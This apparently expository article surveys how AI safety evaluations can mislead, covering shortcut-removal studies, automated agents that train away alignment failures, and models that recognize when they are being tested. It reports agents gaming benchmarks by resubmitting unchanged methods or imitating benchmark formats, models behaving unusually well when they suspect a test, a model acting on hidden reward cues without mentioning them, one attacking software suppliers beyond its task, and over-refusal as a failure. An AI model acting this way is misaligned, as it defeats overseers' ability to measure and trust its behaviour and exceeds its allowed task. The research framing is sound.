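A policy can pass a fair shortcut test and still behave badly elsewhere. Mikula and colleagues applied methods for reducing reliance on a known cue to question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They examined seven cues, including the answer's length and its position in the passage. The methods could reduce reliance on a chosen cue, but accuracy on other question-answering datasets often fell. Sometimes a model that relied more on the cue did much better on those datasets.

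This is because those datasets contained some of the same cues. Models trained on them relied on the cues about as much as models trained on SQuAD did, so removing a shortcut could lower accuracy on both SQuAD and the other datasets. Removing shortcuts may still be useful, but the results show that accuracy on a new dataset is a poor measure of whether a model has removed one, and that a lower reliance score is a poor predictor of that accuracy.

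Mikula and colleagues also warn that a model can reduce its measured reliance on a cue by getting worse. If its accuracy is 90% where the cue helps and 60% where it doesn't, lowering the first figure to 60% closes the gap without improving anything. A policy that refuses every prompt would also show no difference between prompts with "kill" and prompts with "stop". The developer should report both the difference and how well the policy does on prompts where the cue doesn't help.

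More recent work on policies is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, they tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks, without seeing the test examples. A method's result on one benchmark was

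(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

which is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. A shortcut that works only for one style of prompt therefore earns nothing. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised requests with a string of added characters, a fictional persona or a change of wording.

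The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never been told about. Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods with Petri, an automated audit that simulates adversarial conversations. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the improvement did not generalize when the agents optimized against only one benchmark.

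That last result helps reconcile Chen and colleagues' study with Mikula and colleagues' findings. A model that relies less on one cue can still use others, but fewer shortcuts would let it improve on several different benchmarks at once. The two studies also measured different things, task accuracy for Mikula and colleagues and specific kinds of misbehavior for Chen and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated on the tests in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would give it a higher score, which is another reason to repeat measurements. In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, but none of those methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.

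Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In the main experiments, they rejected methods that damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following, but this filter could miss a jailbreak fix that also causes over-refusal. In later experiments, they also rejected methods that increased over-refusal. In one of these, on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimized against the same kind of audit, so this result is weaker evidence of generalization than the results on hidden benchmarks.

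### When the policy recognizes a test

All of these tests assume that a policy responds to test prompts as it would to similar prompts from real users. This was reasonable for the NLP classifiers. BERT's errors on McCoy and colleagues' HANS dataset came from its shortcuts, not from detecting that it was being tested. A chat model's training data includes descriptions of safety tests, so the model may classify a prompt as a test and respond differently because of it.

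Suppose a policy refuses 99% of harmful requests when it classifies them as tests and 90% when it doesn't. If it classifies half the test prompts and 1% of the real ones as tests, it will fail on 5.5% of the test prompts and 9.9% of the real ones. If it classifies every test prompt as a test, the measured failure rate drops to 1%, while the real one stays at 9.9%. Adding more test prompts would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the real one. This gap could appear even if the two sets of prompts matched in topic, wording and harmfulness, because it depends on whether the policy classifies a prompt as a test.

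In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 "would generally behave unusually well" after recognizing a test, as quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The evaluation group Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's test samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI likens tests in which a model reasons about its grading to tests whose questions it saw in training.

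A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. According to Forkast, Apollo found remarks about being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower rate could mean either that GPT-5.6 Sol is less aware of being tested or that its awareness is harder to see.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. For each transcript, they read the descriptions at 50 random points in the response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations.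 In seven of those ten, the model itself never mentioned a test. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

These percentages measure the model's beliefs only indirectly. The descriptions often contain false details, and each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged by mistake. If one description in a thousand were wrongly flagged, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would be too. The method can also miss awareness, as it did on a blackmail test where the model mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did. But the measurements moved in the expected direction when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model toward or away from a representation of being tested. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests did not raise the measured awareness on any of eleven evaluations, and it often lowered it.

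Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, but unspoken information about grading did in another experiment with Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, turned the edit into a steering direction and applied it to a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is a toy example, and the behavior was sensitive to the exact prompt, but it is causal evidence that a policy's internal representation of its grading can affect its output without being mentioned there.

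The effect can also make a policy look worse than it is. Using the same method on an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model seemed to recognize a test and behaved well, and others where it seemed to know that the test was checking for refusals but complied anyway. Most of these transcripts came from a set already flagged as concerning, so they do not show how common either pattern is. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation, the model attacked software suppliers outside its assigned task, but it often considered that the environment might be fake. If the model attacks only simulated targets, the test overstates the danger. However, models from other companies have acted outside their task after wrongly calling parts of a real environment simulated.

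Paired tests have this problem too. If the policy recognizes both versions of a prompt as tests, it may treat them alike, even if the word "kill" would change its response to a real user. The edit can also change how much a prompt looks like a test, since harmless questions with alarming words are a familiar test format. A developer can vary the realism of the prompts as well as their wording, or replay real tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, keeping each conversation up to the last turn and having GPT-6 Astra continue it with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original conversations. Astra took about 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness.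 Awareness that appeared in the reasoning therefore probably does not explain the improvement, but OpenAI could not exclude tasks in which a model recognized the replay and its reasoning did not show it.
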